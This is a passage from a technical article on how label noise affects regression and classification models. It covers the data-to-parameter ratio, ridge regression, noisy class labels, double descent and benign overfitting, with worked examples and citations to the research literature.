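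The same change appears in nearest-neighbour averaging, which has no parameters. Curth (2024), in *Classical Statistical (In-Sample) Intuitions Don't Generalize Well*, simulated 100 training examples of a smooth function of five inputs. At the training inputs, copying the nearest label has no bias, since the nearest label is the point's own. At new inputs, the nearest example lies some distance away, and averaging several neighbours had both lower bias and lower variance than copying one label. Even without label noise, an intermediate number of neighbours predicted best.

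### Models that fit every label

An interpolating model reproduces its training labels exactly, so it has n degrees of freedom whatever it predicts at other inputs. Its training error is zero, and the optimism formula gives an error of 2σ² on fresh labels at the same inputs. Half of this comes from errors in the training labels, which the model has copied, and half from errors in the fresh labels.

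That result is correct, but it doesn't distinguish good interpolating models from bad ones. In the ten-point example, the degree-nine polynomial and the rule of copying the nearest label both have 10 degrees of freedom, but at x = 10 the polynomial's prediction has 184,755 times the variance of the copied label. Patil and colleagues point out that the excess risk of some interpolating models shrinks to zero at new inputs as the data grow, while at the training inputs it stays fixed at σ². Complexity measures taken at new inputs, such as theirs and the one in *A U-turn on Double Descent*, do distinguish between interpolating models. Allerbo and Schön (2026), in *A Rigorous, Tractable Measure of Model Complexity*, object that these measures peak at p = n in linear regression instead of rising steadily with the size of the model.

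Curth notes that statisticians developed much of their thinking about overfitting for fresh labels at the training inputs, where the fixed score of 2σ² makes a second fall in test error beyond the interpolation threshold impossible. In Curth's regression with 100 training examples, the error at the training inputs leveled off once the number of features reached 100, and only the error at new inputs fell again.

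## When there are more data points than parameters

Premise 5 is that having many more data points than parameters reduces the harm from label noise. A linear model with p parameters can fit label errors in only p independent directions, however many labels it trains on, so each extra data point reduces the average effect of the noise on the model's predictions.

### Averaging repeated measurements

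The simplest model has one parameter, a constant, which least squares sets to the average of the labels. Suppose we measure the same quantity n times with independent errors e₁, …, eₙ of variance σ². The average is wrong by (e₁ + … + eₙ)/n. Squaring the sum gives n terms like e₁² and n(n − 1) cross terms like e₁e₂. Each squared term averages σ², and each cross term averages zero because the errors are independent and centred on zero. The variance of the average is therefore nσ²/n² = σ²/n. With a hundred measurements, the typical error is a tenth of what it is with one.

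The same cancellation works for models with many parameters. *Nonparametric Regression on Fixed-Cardinality Subsets* (2026), which studies how to predict a number from a set of fixed size, uses it in a proof. Because the errors are independent and have zero mean, every term that pairs two different observations drops out, and the remaining noise term is at most σ²p/n.

### Projecting n errors onto p directions

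We can also see the result geometrically. The n label errors form a vector E in n-dimensional space, whose squared length averages nσ². The constant model gives every data point the same fitted value, so its fitted values can vary along only one direction in that space. Least squares puts the part of E along this direction, whose squared length averages σ², into the fitted values. The rest of E, whose squared length averages (n − 1)σ², stays in the training errors.

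With p parameters, the fit can move along p perpendicular directions. The component of E along each direction has an average square of σ², so on average the model fits a total of pσ² of squared noise and discards (n − p)σ². Dividing pσ² by the n training inputs gives the average variance in premise 5, σ²p/n. Lecture notes from the University of Washington contain the same proof, which multiplies the noise by a matrix that projects it onto the fitted directions.

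The total amount of fitted noise, pσ², does not depend on n. With 1,000 data points instead of 100, the 20-parameter regression from the previous section would still fit 20σ² of noise, but spread over ten times as many points.

### New inputs

The variance is larger at new inputs, by an amount that depends on leverage. Let h be the variance of the prediction at a new input divided by σ². If we added that input to the training set, its leverage would be ℓ = h/(1 + h). In the earlier two-point example, h was 181 at x = 1, so the third point had leverage 181/182. Rearranging gives h = ℓ/(1 − ℓ), and *Exact minimax risk for linear least squares* (Mourtada, 2019) uses this to write the excess risk as σ² times the average of ℓ/(1 − ℓ).

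The n + 1 leverages in the enlarged training set add up to p, so their average is p/(n + 1). If every leverage equalled that average, the excess risk would be σ²p/(n − p + 1). But ℓ/(1 − ℓ) rises faster and faster as ℓ approaches 1, so uneven leverages push the average up. This makes σ²p/(n − p + 1) a lower limit for every distribution of inputs. For normally distributed inputs the exact value, already part of the optimism formula for new inputs, is only slightly higher:

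excess risk = σ²p/(n − p − 1)

Normal inputs are therefore almost the easiest case. Mourtada also proves that no other method can guarantee a lower excess risk than least squares if the true parameters could be anything.

The table gives the results for 20 parameters and a noise variance of 1.

| Data points n | n/p | Excess risk at the training inputs, p/n | Excess risk at new inputs, p/(n − p − 1) |
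|---|---|---|---|
| 22 | 1.1 | 0.91 | 20 |
| 40 | 2 | 0.50 | 1.05 |
| 100 | 5 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| 1,000 | 50 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

With 22 data points and 20 parameters, the problem is overdetermined, but least squares discards the noise in only two of 22 directions. The training inputs also usually vary very little along at least one direction in feature space, so the excess risk at new inputs is 20 times the noise variance. Excess risk depends on the number of parameters as well as on the number of surplus points, n − p. With 80 surplus points, it is 0.25 times the noise variance for 20 parameters but about 25 times for 2,000. With 2,000 parameters, reducing the excess risk to 0.25 times the noise variance takes about 10,000 data points.

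Hastie, Montanari and colleagues (2019) show in *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation* that if n and p both grow while the ratio γ = p/n stays fixed below 1, the excess risk of least squares approaches σ²γ/(1 − γ), even if the features are correlated. By this formula, keeping the excess risk below a tenth of the noise variance σ² takes more than 11 data points per parameter. If the signal and noise have equal variance, least squares with fewer than two data points per parameter does worse than predicting zero for every input.

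A high ratio of data points to parameters doesn't help with a feature that the training data barely cover. Suppose a yes/no feature is present in 1% of patients. About 37% of training sets of 100 patients contain nobody with the feature, so they carry no information about its effect, even for a model with only two parameters. Mourtada shows that the worst-case excess risk is infinite when such gaps are possible, and more data make them rarer but don't rule them out.

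### Ridge regression

Ridge regression, which Hoerl and Kennard proposed in 1970, gives some of the protection of extra data without collecting any. It minimizes the sum of squared training errors plus λ times the sum of the squared parameters, where λ is a positive number that the analyst chooses. The solution is

β = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹XᵀY

Along each direction, ridge multiplies the least-squares estimate by the shrinkage factor s²/(s² + λ), where s is the singular value. *Ridge Regularization* (Hastie, 2020) gives formulas for the resulting variance and bias. The table applies these formulas to three directions, with λ = 1, a noise variance of 1 and a true coefficient of 1 in each direction.

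| Singular value s | Shrinkage factor | Least squares: variance | Ridge: variance | Ridge: squared bias | Ridge: total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.990 | 0.01 | 0.010 | 0.0001 | 0.010 |
| 1 | 0.500 | 1 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.500 |
| 0.1 | 0.010 | 100 | 0.010 | 0.980 | 0.990 |

Ridge barely changes the estimate in the strong direction. In the weak direction it removes nearly all the noise and nearly all the signal. This reduces the error here because the true coefficient is only 1, so shrinking the estimate almost to zero gives a squared error of about 1, compared with 100 for least squares. If the true coefficient in the weak direction were 20, ridge would estimate it as about 0.2 on average, and its squared error would be 392, worse than the 100 of least squares.

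Hastie points out that ridge regression gives the same solution as ordinary least squares with p extra, artificial data points, one at distance √λ along each feature axis, all with the label 0. These points give the inputs some spread in every direction, but their made-up labels pull every coefficient towards zero, which causes the bias.

In the worst row of the earlier table, least squares has an excess risk of 20 with 22 data points and 20 parameters. If the true parameters are random, with mean zero and variance 0.25, predicting zero everywhere would have an excess risk of 5. The best λ is then the noise variance divided by the parameter variance, which is 4, and ridge with this λ reduces the excess risk to about 1.6. Least squares would need about 33 data points instead of 22 to do as well.

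In practice nobody knows the variance of the true parameters, so analysts choose λ by cross-validation. Hastie simulated 100 examples with 54 features and found that the least-squares coefficients were unbiased but "wild", while the best ridge coefficients were much closer to the true values. Leave-one-out cross-validation, which predicts each training label from a model fitted to all the other examples, gave a reasonable λ. Stopping gradient descent early shrinks the coefficients along the weak directions in a similar way.

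### What averaging requires

All of these results depend on the cross terms averaging zero. If every pair of errors has correlation ρ, the variance of an average of n measurements is

σ²/n + ρσ²(n − 1)/n

The second term approaches ρσ² as n grows. With a correlation of only 0.1, a thousand measurements give a variance of 0.101σ², about the same as ten independent ones. In the extreme case, where each example is copied ten times with the same label, n is ten times larger but the least-squares fit doesn't change. The n in p/n therefore has to be the number of independent errors.

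Label errors that don't average to zero cause a different problem. Suppose the signal is 1 + 2x, as in the ten-point example, and an instrument adds 5% to every reading. As data accumulate, the fitted line approaches 1.05 + 2.1x instead of the true signal. Least squares discards most random label noise, which is spread over n directions, but it keeps all of this error because the error is itself a linear function of x, which the model can fit exactly. Held-out labels from the same instrument contain the same error, so the measured test error doesn't reveal it.

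Under premise 1, a label error that depends only on the input is part of f(x) rather than noise, so the classical account explains little about it.

### Random flips of class labels

Errors in class labels don't average to zero. If "cat" is coded as 1 and every other class as 0, any error in the label of an example that is certainly a cat is −1, so averaging many labels gives a biased estimate of the probability of "cat". But this bias doesn't affect accuracy if the most probable class stays the same.

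With two classes, let p be the true probability of "cat" for a given input, a the chance that an annotator labels a cat as a dog, and b the chance that an annotator labels a dog as a cat. *Robust Classification with Noisy Labels Based on Posterior Maximization* (2025) derives the probability of the label "cat":

noisy probability = (1 − a − b)p + b

If the flip rates a and b both equal 0.3, a true probability of 0.8 becomes 0.62 and one of 0.2 becomes 0.38. Both move towards one half, but neither crosses it. A model with unlimited data would therefore still choose the label that is truly more likely, even though its probabilities would be wrong, as long as the shared flip rate stayed below one half.

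Label errors can change a classifier's decisions when one class is mislabeled more often than the other. Suppose annotators label 40% of dogs as cats but never label cats as dogs. If a picture has a true probability p of showing a cat, the probability that it is labeled "cat" is 0.6p + 0.4, which exceeds one half whenever p is above 1/6. The best classifier for the noisy labels therefore predicts "cat" for every picture with p between 1/6 and 1/2, even though a dog is more likely. If every picture shows clearly which animal it is, p is always 0 or 1, so the errors don't change the best classifier's decisions.

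Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (*Label Noise*, 2024) give general conditions for what they call immunity, where the best classifier for the noisy labels is also the best for the true ones. Their results cover K classes.

- If the input fully determines the class, immunity holds exactly when the correct label is the most common one for each class at every input. The errors may depend on the input and may favor particular wrong classes.
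- For immunity whatever the true class probabilities are, the flips must be uniform. Every wrong class must be equally likely, and the share of wrong labels must be below (K − 1)/K.

With ten classes and uniform flips, the correct label remains the most common one at each input until 90% of labels are wrong. If 80% are wrong, the correct class still has 20% of the labels, while each wrong class has about 9%. In the researchers' simulations, a small network trained on handwritten digits with uniform flips stayed close to the best possible accuracy until the noise rate neared 90%, then its accuracy fell sharply. With two classes, the drop came at 50%.

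Immunity concerns what a model learns from unlimited data, but noisy labels still slow learning. Zhu and colleagues measure the slowdown by comparing how far the correct class leads the other classes in the noisy labels and in the true labels. With 80% uniform flips and ten classes, the lead in the noisy labels is one ninth of the lead in the true labels. Their upper bound on the extra error is inversely proportional to this fraction and to the square root of the number of examples, so the same guarantee takes 81 times as many examples as with true labels.

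Human labeling errors are not uniform, but they can be close enough to uniform that a classifier trained on them is still accurate. Zhu and colleagues used human labels for CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes. In the worst set of labels, about 40% were wrong. They trained a linear classifier on that set without correcting for the errors, using image features that an existing network had learned without labels. The classifier reached 95.7% accuracy on true labels, compared with 98.7% when trained on a cleaner set that combined several annotators' answers. By comparing two such classifiers, one trained on clean labels and one on noisy labels, they estimated that the best classifiers for the two kinds of label disagree on at most about 4% of images. They also prove that, in the worst case, no method trained only on noisy labels can avoid errors on inputs where the best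 classifiers disagree.

### Errors concentrated on certain inputs

Annotators make more mistakes on some inputs than on others. *Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion for classification with label noise* (2026) gives the example of a blurry X-ray, which a doctor is more likely to misread than a clear one. Labels on blurry X-rays carry information about the patients only if the chance of calling a sick patient healthy and the chance of calling a healthy patient sick add up to less than 1. If they add up to exactly 1, sick and healthy patients are equally likely to be labeled "sick".

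The overall share of wrong labels can therefore be misleading. Suppose 10% of labels in a two-class problem are wrong. If the errors fall evenly on all inputs, the best classifier does not change. If they all fall on the same tenth of the inputs, every label there is wrong, and a model with enough data learns to misclassify that tenth. It would score 100% on held-out data with the same label errors.

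Although label errors near the boundary between two classes can move it, they do less harm than errors far from it. If doctors label every borderline patient "healthy", a model learns to do the same, and with more cases it reproduces that pattern more precisely. But for a borderline patient the right answer is only slightly more probable than the wrong one, so each bad decision adds little to the average error rate. Far from the boundary, the true class is nearly certain, so a bad decision adds more.

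In *Robustness to Label Noise Depends on the Shape of the Noise Distribution* (2022), Oyen, Kucer and colleagues tested this on artificial data with up to ten classes, where they knew the true probabilities. They compared several ways of choosing which labels to flip. Relabeling the examples farthest from the boundary as the most likely wrong class did the most harm, reducing the network's accuracy substantially even when only 10% or 20% of the labels were wrong.

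They then flipped labels in CIFAR-10 and in CIFAR-100, a similar set with 100 classes, and trained a standard image network on each. In one condition, the chance of a flip depended only on the image's class. In the other, it was highest for images whose numerical features were most typical of their class. The table gives accuracy on true labels when each class's wrong labels were divided among five other classes.

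| Share of labels flipped | CIFAR-10, flips by class | CIFAR-10, flips by image | CIFAR-100, flips by class | CIFAR-100, flips by image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 80.8% | 78.7% | 57.5% | 54.6% |
| 40% | 66.9% | 63.7% | 47.8% | 39.3% |
| 60% | 48.7% | 40.7% | 34.2% | 22.7% |
| 80% | 19.4% | 17.6% | 15.2% | 8.7% |

Image-dependent flips did more harm at every level, by 2 to 12 percentage points. This effect was much smaller than in the artificial data, perhaps because an image's fingerprint only roughly approximates its true class probabilities. When all the mislabeled images of a class were given the same wrong label, the difference on CIFAR-10 was under 2 points, and image-dependent flips did less harm in three of the four comparisons.

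The amount of noise mattered more than its pattern in these experiments. In theory, if each class's wrong labels are spread evenly over five other classes, the best classifier should be unaffected until about 83% of the labels are wrong. The network had already lost a great deal of accuracy when 40% were wrong. The theory assumes unlimited data, but a real network trains on a limited set and can memorize individual labels.

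### Larger models and systematic errors

A more flexible model may be better at learning label errors that follow a pattern. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller found evidence of this in ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021). They used a trained model's predictions to flag suspicious test labels, and asked five people to judge each one. They estimated that at least 3.3% of test labels were wrong on average across ten well-known datasets, and about 6% in ImageNet. Most of the errors were systematic confusions between similar classes.

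They then compared 34 existing ImageNet models on the images whose labels the reviewers had corrected. NASNet, a large network, ranked first on the original wrong labels and 29th on the corrected ones. ResNet-18, a much smaller network, went from last to first. Thirteen CIFAR-10 models followed the same trend.

None of the models had trained on these test images, so they could not have memorized the wrong labels individually. No model could predict purely random errors on new images better than chance, so the larger networks must have learned something about how the labels go wrong, either from similar mistakes in the training data or because developers had chosen the networks' designs based on scores on these test labels. Northcutt and colleagues list both explanations, along with a greater sensitivity to the change in labels, but do not distinguish between them.

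The evidence has two limits. On the whole ImageNet test set, removing the wrong labels hardly changed the ranking of models, because only 2.9% of the scored images had corrected labels. The researchers calculated that ResNet-18 would overtake the larger ResNet-50 if that share rose to about 9%. The choice of images may also have favored certain models. The researchers used a ResNet-50 to flag possible label errors in ImageNet, so a wrong label that this network also predicted was unlikely to be flagged. ResNet-50 rose from 20th place to 2nd on the corrected labels.

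Wrong labels do not always do more harm in larger networks. Liu and Lu (2026), in *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, trained two-layer networks with heavy label noise on modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around after a fixed value, as hours do on a clock. With suitable training settings, the larger networks tended to predict new examples better. The correct answers follow a strict rule, and errors without a pattern give a larger network nothing extra to learn about new inputs.

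Isolated and connected errors also affect language models differently. *Shape of Thought* (2025) describes a 2024 study by Havrilla and Iyer of models that learn from worked solutions containing mistakes. The models tolerated many local errors, such as a single miscalculation, but even a few logical errors that corrupted every later step did serious damage. Those later wrong steps share one cause, so they do not cancel as independent errors would.

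## When parameters equal or outnumber data points

A linear model with at least as many parameters (p) as data points (n) can match every training label, including the noise. When p exceeds n, many sets of parameter values match the labels, and the usual choice is the one with the smallest norm. With this choice, label noise adds the most error to predictions at p = n, and adds less as p grows beyond n.

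### An irrelevant feature

In the earlier two-point example, a label error of 0.1 moves the prediction at x = 1 from 3 to 4. Suppose each input also has a third feature, unrelated to the label, which equals 1 for the first training point, −1 for the second and 0 for the new input. The minimum-norm solution still matches both labels, but the label error now adds 0.055 to the prediction instead of 1.

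Without the third feature, the model can match the gap of 0.3 between the two labels only with a slope of 3. With it, a small coefficient on the third feature accounts for 98% of the gap, because the two points differ by 2 in that feature and by only 0.1 in x. The third feature is 0 at the new input, so it has no effect on the prediction there.

The third feature absorbs the true slope along with the error, so the prediction at x = 1 falls to 1.21, which is further from 3 than the original prediction of 4.

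### Why the noise peaks at p = n

The propagation formula divides the label noise along each direction by that direction's singular value, s_r. If the features of a new input are independent with variance 1, each direction adds σ²/s_r² to the variance of the prediction on average. The total is σ² times the sum of 1/s_r², so a single tiny singular value can make it very large.

The number of directions is the smaller of n and p. Below the interpolation threshold, each extra feature adds a direction, and the smallest singular value can only fall or stay the same. Above the threshold, the number of directions stays at n, and an extra feature can only increase the spread of the training inputs along them, so no singular value falls. With 100 training inputs and 100 independent, normally distributed features, the smallest singular value is typically about 0.05, and that direction alone multiplies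 σ² by more than 300. The smallest singular value rises to about 4 with 200 features and about 22 with 1,000.

For normal features and p > n + 1, the average of the total is

variance from label noise = σ² · n/(p − n − 1)

This is the formula for the overdetermined case with n and p swapped. With n = 100, the variance is about 11σ² at p = 110, 1.0σ² at p = 200 and 0.11σ² at p = 1,000. From p = 99 to p = 101, each training set still gives a finite error, but sets with a very small singular value are common enough to make the average infinite.

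Hastie and colleagues prove that as n and p grow together, the variance approaches σ²n/(p − n) if the features are independent, have equal variance, and don't take very extreme values. They get the same limit for one kind of feature made by a neural network with random, untrained weights, even though those features are not independent.

When p is much larger than n, the training inputs are nearly perpendicular to one another. The dot product of an input with itself is about p, but the dot product of two different inputs is about √p in size because most of its terms cancel. To match a label error eᵢ, the minimum-norm solution adds roughly (eᵢ/p)xᵢ to the parameters. This changes the prediction at xᵢ by eᵢ and the prediction at a new input by about eᵢ/√p. With 1,000 features, about 3% of each error reaches a new prediction, and 100 such contributions with random signs have a combined variance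 of about 0.1σ². Premise 3 still holds because every fitted error changes predictions elsewhere, but the changes are small.

### The lost signal

The minimum-norm solution also loses the signal in the directions that the training inputs do not cover. If the features are independent and normal with equal variance, it loses on average a fraction 1 − n/p of the signal's variance, which is 90% with 100 data points and 1,000 features.

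The table combines the two effects for n = 100, a noise variance of 1 and a signal variance of 5. The last column gives the excess risk of ridge regression with the best penalty, computed from the formula Hastie and colleagues derive for large n and p.

| Parameters p | Variance from noise | Lost signal | Excess risk, least squares or minimum norm | Excess risk, best ridge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
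| 50 | 1.02 | 0 | 1.02 | 0.74 |
| 90 | 10.0 | 0 | 10.0 | 1.59 |
| 100 | infinite | 0 | infinite | 1.79 |
| 110 | 11.1 | 0.45 | 11.6 | 1.98 |
| 200 | 1.01 | 2.50 | 3.51 | 3.11 |
| 1,000 | 0.11 | 4.50 | 4.61 | 4.59 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 4.95 | 4.96 | 4.96 |

With 10,000 parameters, the noise adds almost no error, but the model is barely better than predicting zero for every input, which has an excess risk of 5. The best interpolating model has about 180 parameters and an excess risk of 3.5, while a least-squares regression with 20 parameters has an excess risk of 0.25.

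Hastie and colleagues show that this pattern is general when the features have equal variance and the model includes every feature the signal depends on. The risk is always lowest below the threshold. If the signal variance is no larger than the noise variance, the minimum-norm solution never does better than predicting zero, however large p is. Ridge regression with the best penalty has a lower risk than the minimum-norm solution at every ratio of p to n, and its risk has no peak. Choosing the penalty by leave-one-out cross-validation gives the same risk in the limit.

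Each row of the table is a different problem, with the same amount of signal spread over a different number of features. The table therefore does not show what happens when an analyst adds features to a model of one fixed signal.

### Adding features that carry signal

Hastie and colleagues also study a model that is given only some of the features on which the signal depends. If the features are independent, the signal from the missing ones acts as extra label noise, which raises the peak at p = n. Beyond that threshold, adding features can then reduce the error by shrinking the variance and capturing more of the signal.

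In one of their examples, the signal variance is 5, the noise variance is 1, and a model with p features and n data points misses a share (1 + p/n)^−1.5 of the signal variance. With 100 data points, their formulas give the minimum-norm solution an error, not counting the label noise, of 5 with no features. The error falls to 4.93 at about 10 features, rises without limit as the number of features approaches 100, and then falls to its minimum of 4.33 at about 350. This is full double descent, with the error falling on both sides of the threshold.

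Interpolation's error of 4.33 is only slightly better than predicting zero. Ridge regression with the best penalty reaches its lowest error, about 3.67, with roughly 110 features. This is close to p = n, where the minimum-norm solution performs worst.

### Benign overfitting

When all features have the same variance, every feature that dilutes the noise also dilutes the signal. An interpolating model can do much better if the inputs vary a lot along a few directions that carry the signal and only a little along many others. Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019), in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*, worked out exactly when the minimum-norm solution fits all the noise with almost no loss of prediction accuracy, which they call benign overfitting.

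Let t₁ ≥ t₂ ≥ t₃ … be the variances of the inputs along perpendicular directions, from strongest to weakest. Bartlett and colleagues define two effective ranks, which measure how many directions are left, in effect, after the strongest k have been set aside:

r_k = (t_{k+1} + t_{k+2} + …) / t_{k+1}

R_k = (t_{k+1} + t_{k+2} + …)² / (t_{k+1}² + t_{k+2}² + …)

If the m remaining directions all have the same variance, both ranks equal m, and if a few directions dominate, both are smaller. The critical index k* is the smallest k for which r_k is at least bn, where b is a constant greater than 1. It separates the strong directions from the rest, whose variance is spread over many more directions than there are data points.

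Their theorem states that, if k* is less than a fixed fraction of n, the label noise adds to the excess risk, up to constant factors,

σ² · (k*/n + n/R_{k*})

The term k*/n is the usual excess risk from noise in a regression with k* parameters. The term n/R is the excess risk from fitting the rest of the noise in the weak directions. For p equal-variance features with p far above n, k* is 0 and R is p, so the formula gives n/p, close to the exact value, n/(p − n − 1). If k* is not below that fraction of n, the expected excess risk is at least a constant times σ², however large n is.

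The theorem's upper bound on the lost signal is also small if r₀, the total variance of the inputs divided by the largest variance in any direction, is small compared with n. Overfitting is therefore benign if there are few strong directions and a great many weak ones whose total variance is not too large.

### One strong direction and 10,000 weak ones

Suppose that n = 100, one direction has variance 1, and 10,000 directions have variance 0.0001 each. The weak variances add up to 1, so r₀ = 2/1 = 2, which is far below n. Setting aside the strong direction gives r₁ = 1/0.0001 = 10,000, a hundred times n, so k* = 1 as long as b is at most 100. R₁ is also 10,000. The noise term is

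1/100 + 100/10,000 = 0.02

or about 2% of σ², up to constants.

We can check this with XXᵀ, the matrix of inner products between training inputs. The weak directions add about 1 to the inner product of each input with itself, but only about 0.01 in size, with a random sign, to the inner product of two different inputs. Their contribution is therefore close to the identity matrix I, which is what ridge regression on the strong direction alone would add with λ = 1.

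The strong direction has a squared singular value of about 100, so this built-in penalty multiplies its coefficient by 100/101. Noise in that coefficient adds about 0.01σ² to the variance of a prediction. The weak features fit the rest of the labels, which includes nearly all of the noise. At a new input, about 1% of the error in each training label reappears in the prediction with a random sign, and the 100 errors together add another 0.01σ². The model fits every wrong label exactly and still predicts almost as well as a one-parameter regression that ignores the weak features.

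The result depends on each part of the set-up:

- If the signal lay along the weak directions, the model would keep only about 1% of it, and the excess risk would be close to that of predicting zero.
- If 200 weak directions shared the same total variance, the noise would add about σ², since n/(p − n − 1) is close to 1 for 200 features.
- If the 10,000 weak directions had variance 0.01 each, their built-in penalty would be 100, and the model would halve the coefficient of the strong direction.

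Bartlett and colleagues point out that when the inputs have infinitely many directions with fixed variances, overfitting is benign only under narrow conditions. If the k-th variance is proportional to k^−α with a logarithmic correction, α must equal 1 and the correction must be strong enough to keep the total variance finite. Many more patterns work when the number of directions is finite but grows faster than n. For example, the variances can fall off very quickly if the inputs also contain a little random noise in every direction. The proof assumes that the inputs vary independently along the different directions, and Bartlett and colleagues note that very wide neural networks, which behave almost like linear models, do not meet this assumption.

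### When interpolation predicts best

The weak directions can act as such a strong ridge penalty that adding an explicit one makes predictions worse. Hastie and colleagues give an example in which the label depends on a few hidden variables, and every observed feature is a noisy measurement of them. A hospital might record thousands of blood markers that all reflect the same few underlying conditions. Each new marker carries information about the signal, so adding markers does not dilute it. The measurement errors in the features average out as p grows, and they act as a ridge penalty in the same way as the weak directions.

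In this model, the test error of the minimum-norm solution falls steadily as p grows beyond n and is lowest when p is far larger than n. There, the best penalty is zero even though the labels contain noise. Near p = n, a positive penalty still helps. Hastie and colleagues credit Kobak, Lomond and Sanchez with showing in 2020 why the best penalty can be zero when the signal lies along the directions in which the inputs vary most.

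Interpolating noisy labels can therefore be justified when parameters outnumber data points, but not always. In the hidden-variable model, the features already provide about the right amount of regularization. When the features have equal variance and the signal has no special direction, the best penalty is always above zero.

### Other norms

Gradient descent started from zero reaches the parameter list with the smallest sum of squares, but other training methods can reach different solutions. Barzilai and Shamir (2026), in *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions*, note that in some settings Adam, a widely used variant of gradient descent, reaches the solution whose largest parameter is as small as possible.

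They measure the size of a parameter list by adding up the absolute parameters raised to some power and taking the matching root. With a power of 2, the smallest list that fits the data is the usual minimum-norm solution. With an infinite power, the size is the largest absolute parameter. They prove that overfitting can be benign for any power above 1. The features must be independent, with extreme values about as rare as in a normal distribution, but they need not be normal. As before, a few features must carry the signal and many weak ones must absorb the noise.

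The conditions for benign overfitting depend on which norm we minimize. With m weak features of variance t, the usual norm requires tm to be far below n, and n to be far below m. The example with one strong direction meets both conditions, since tm = 1, n = 100 and m = 10,000, so its overfitting is benign. If we minimize the largest parameter instead, the first condition becomes that tm² is far below n, which fails here because tm² = 10,000. The 10,000 weak features can together match much of the labels with tiny parameters that don't raise the maximum, so the solution relies on them too much. With a true coefficient of 1 and a noise variance of 1, Barzilai and Shamir's approximation gives the strong feature a coefficient of about 0.16, so much of the signal is lost.

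Powers close to 1 need far more weak features. For a power of 1.25, n must be far below m^0.4, which is only about 40 when m is 10,000.

At a power of exactly 1, benign overfitting can fail altogether. Earlier work had shown that minimizing the sum of absolute parameters is benign for suitable normal features. Barzilai and Shamir replace these with features that take only two values, plus or minus a constant. They construct label noise for which, with probability at least one in five, the excess risk is at least σ²·log(n)/9, which grows with n. The weak features have to fit the errors that the strong feature leaves. With so many two-valued features, the sum of absolute parameters this takes depends on the single largest error, so minimizing the sum lets one extreme label move the strong feature's coefficient. With normal features, the sum depends on the average squared error, which is much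 more stable.

The proof uses more than 2n·2ⁿ features, a number with over 30 digits for n = 100, so it gives little indication of the size of the effect in ordinary data. But in a simulation in the same paper, with 75 training examples and 2,000 features, the power-1 solution predicts clearly worse than the others.

### Labels with gross errors

The results so far assume that label errors are independent, average zero, and are rarely extreme. In *Double descent for least-squares interpolation on contaminated data*, Werner (2026) simulated labels that break these assumptions. Each training set had 50 examples and between 5 and 5,000 features. When there were at least 20 features, 20 of them determined the signal. Werner raised a tenth, a quarter or half of the training labels by 100 and tested the models on clean data, repeating each setting 500 times.

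The test error of the minimum-norm solution rose until p = n and then fell steadily. With 5,000 features, it was comparable to the error after training on clean labels. Werner concludes that the minimum-norm solution did better than several robust methods, which limit the influence of outliers or remove them. Werner adds that this is not double descent, because the error never fell before the peak.

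The variance formula explains most of this result, but also makes it less impressive. If half the labels are off by 100, the formulas give an excess risk from these errors of about 3,400 with 20 features and about 50 with 5,000. But with 5,000 independent features and 50 examples, the model also loses 99% of the signal. For coefficients drawn from a standard normal distribution, the signal variance is about 20, so the total excess risk is about 70, compared with about 20 for predicting zero everywhere. Even with a tenth of the labels contaminated, the total is about 30. The minimum-norm solution resists the outliers here mainly because its predictions barely depend on the training labels.

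In Werner's simulations, this protection failed when the features averaged 5 instead of 0. Large models trained on contaminated labels no longer had much lower error than small ones. A likely reason is that all inputs then share a strong direction, and label errors that are all positive line up with it. The model would then learn the average label error as part of the signal and add it to every prediction.

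### Is the number of parameters the right measure?

Double descent looks surprising because the error falls again while the model seems to become more complex. In *A U-turn on Double Descent*, Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar argue that beyond p = n the model is not becoming more complex in the relevant sense. They prove that the minimum-norm solution is equivalent to a procedure with two steps:

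1. Find the n directions along which the training inputs vary, without looking at the labels.
2. Fit an ordinary least-squares regression on these n directions.

The number of coefficients fitted to the labels therefore stops at n. Extra features only change the directions found in the first step.

They tested this on 10,000 handwritten digits, with random functions of the pixels as features. Test error followed the classical U shape when they increased the number of fitted directions and kept the number of extra features fixed, but it fell when they added extra features and kept the fitted directions fixed. The usual double-descent curve joins one curve of each kind at p = n. They could move or remove the peak by switching from fitted directions to extra features at a different point, and could produce several peaks by switching several times. The paper finds similar hidden switches in published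 double-descent curves for decision trees and for boosting, which builds a model from many small trees.

"A U-turn on Double Descent" proposes measuring complexity by the effective number of parameters, which is n times the sum of squared label weights, averaged over new inputs. For a minimum-norm fit with n = 100 and equal-variance normal features, this number is about 1,100 at p = 110, 101 at p = 200 and 11 at p = 1,000. The fit with 1,000 parameters therefore passes on about as much label noise to new inputs as a least-squares regression with 10. In the paper's plots of test error against this number, the double-descent curves became U-shaped.

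Luan, Lee and Zhu (2021), in *Predictive Model Degrees of Freedom in Linear Regression*, had earlier extended the classical degrees of freedom to new inputs. For an interpolating model whose label weights do not depend on the labels, their measure is

predictive degrees of freedom = n/2 + (n/2) × (average sum of squared weights at new inputs)

With n = 100, this gives about 606 predictive degrees of freedom at p = 110, 101 at p = 200 and 56 at p = 1,000, while the classical degrees of freedom stay at 100. Predictive degrees of freedom also differ between curves that interpolate points on a line. A curve that copies the nearest label has n, and one that joins neighbouring points with straight lines has 0.83n. For 21 evenly spaced points, a smooth interpolating curve made of degree-eleven polynomial pieces has 1.62n.

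These measures describe how much label noise reaches a new prediction, but they leave out the lost signal. In the table for n = 100, the effective number of parameters falls from 101 at p = 200 to 1 at p = 10,000, while the excess risk rises from 3.5 to 5. A single measure of complexity cannot show that the model is now failing because of lost signal rather than noise. Allerbo and Schön's objection that a measure of complexity should not itself peak at p = n also applies. The formulas of Hastie and colleagues remain correct whichever quantity is on the horizontal axis. *A U-turn on Double Descent* presents its account as complementary to theirs and leaves deep networks as an open question.

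An analyst choosing between interpolating models can avoid the dispute by estimating the test error directly. Hastie and colleagues give a formula for leave-one-out cross-validation of the minimum-norm solution that requires no refitting. When the model trains on every example except i, its error on example i is the i-th entry of (XXᵀ)⁻¹Y divided by the i-th diagonal entry of (XXᵀ)⁻¹. The two-point line has zero training error, but its leave-one-out errors are −0.287 and 0.3.

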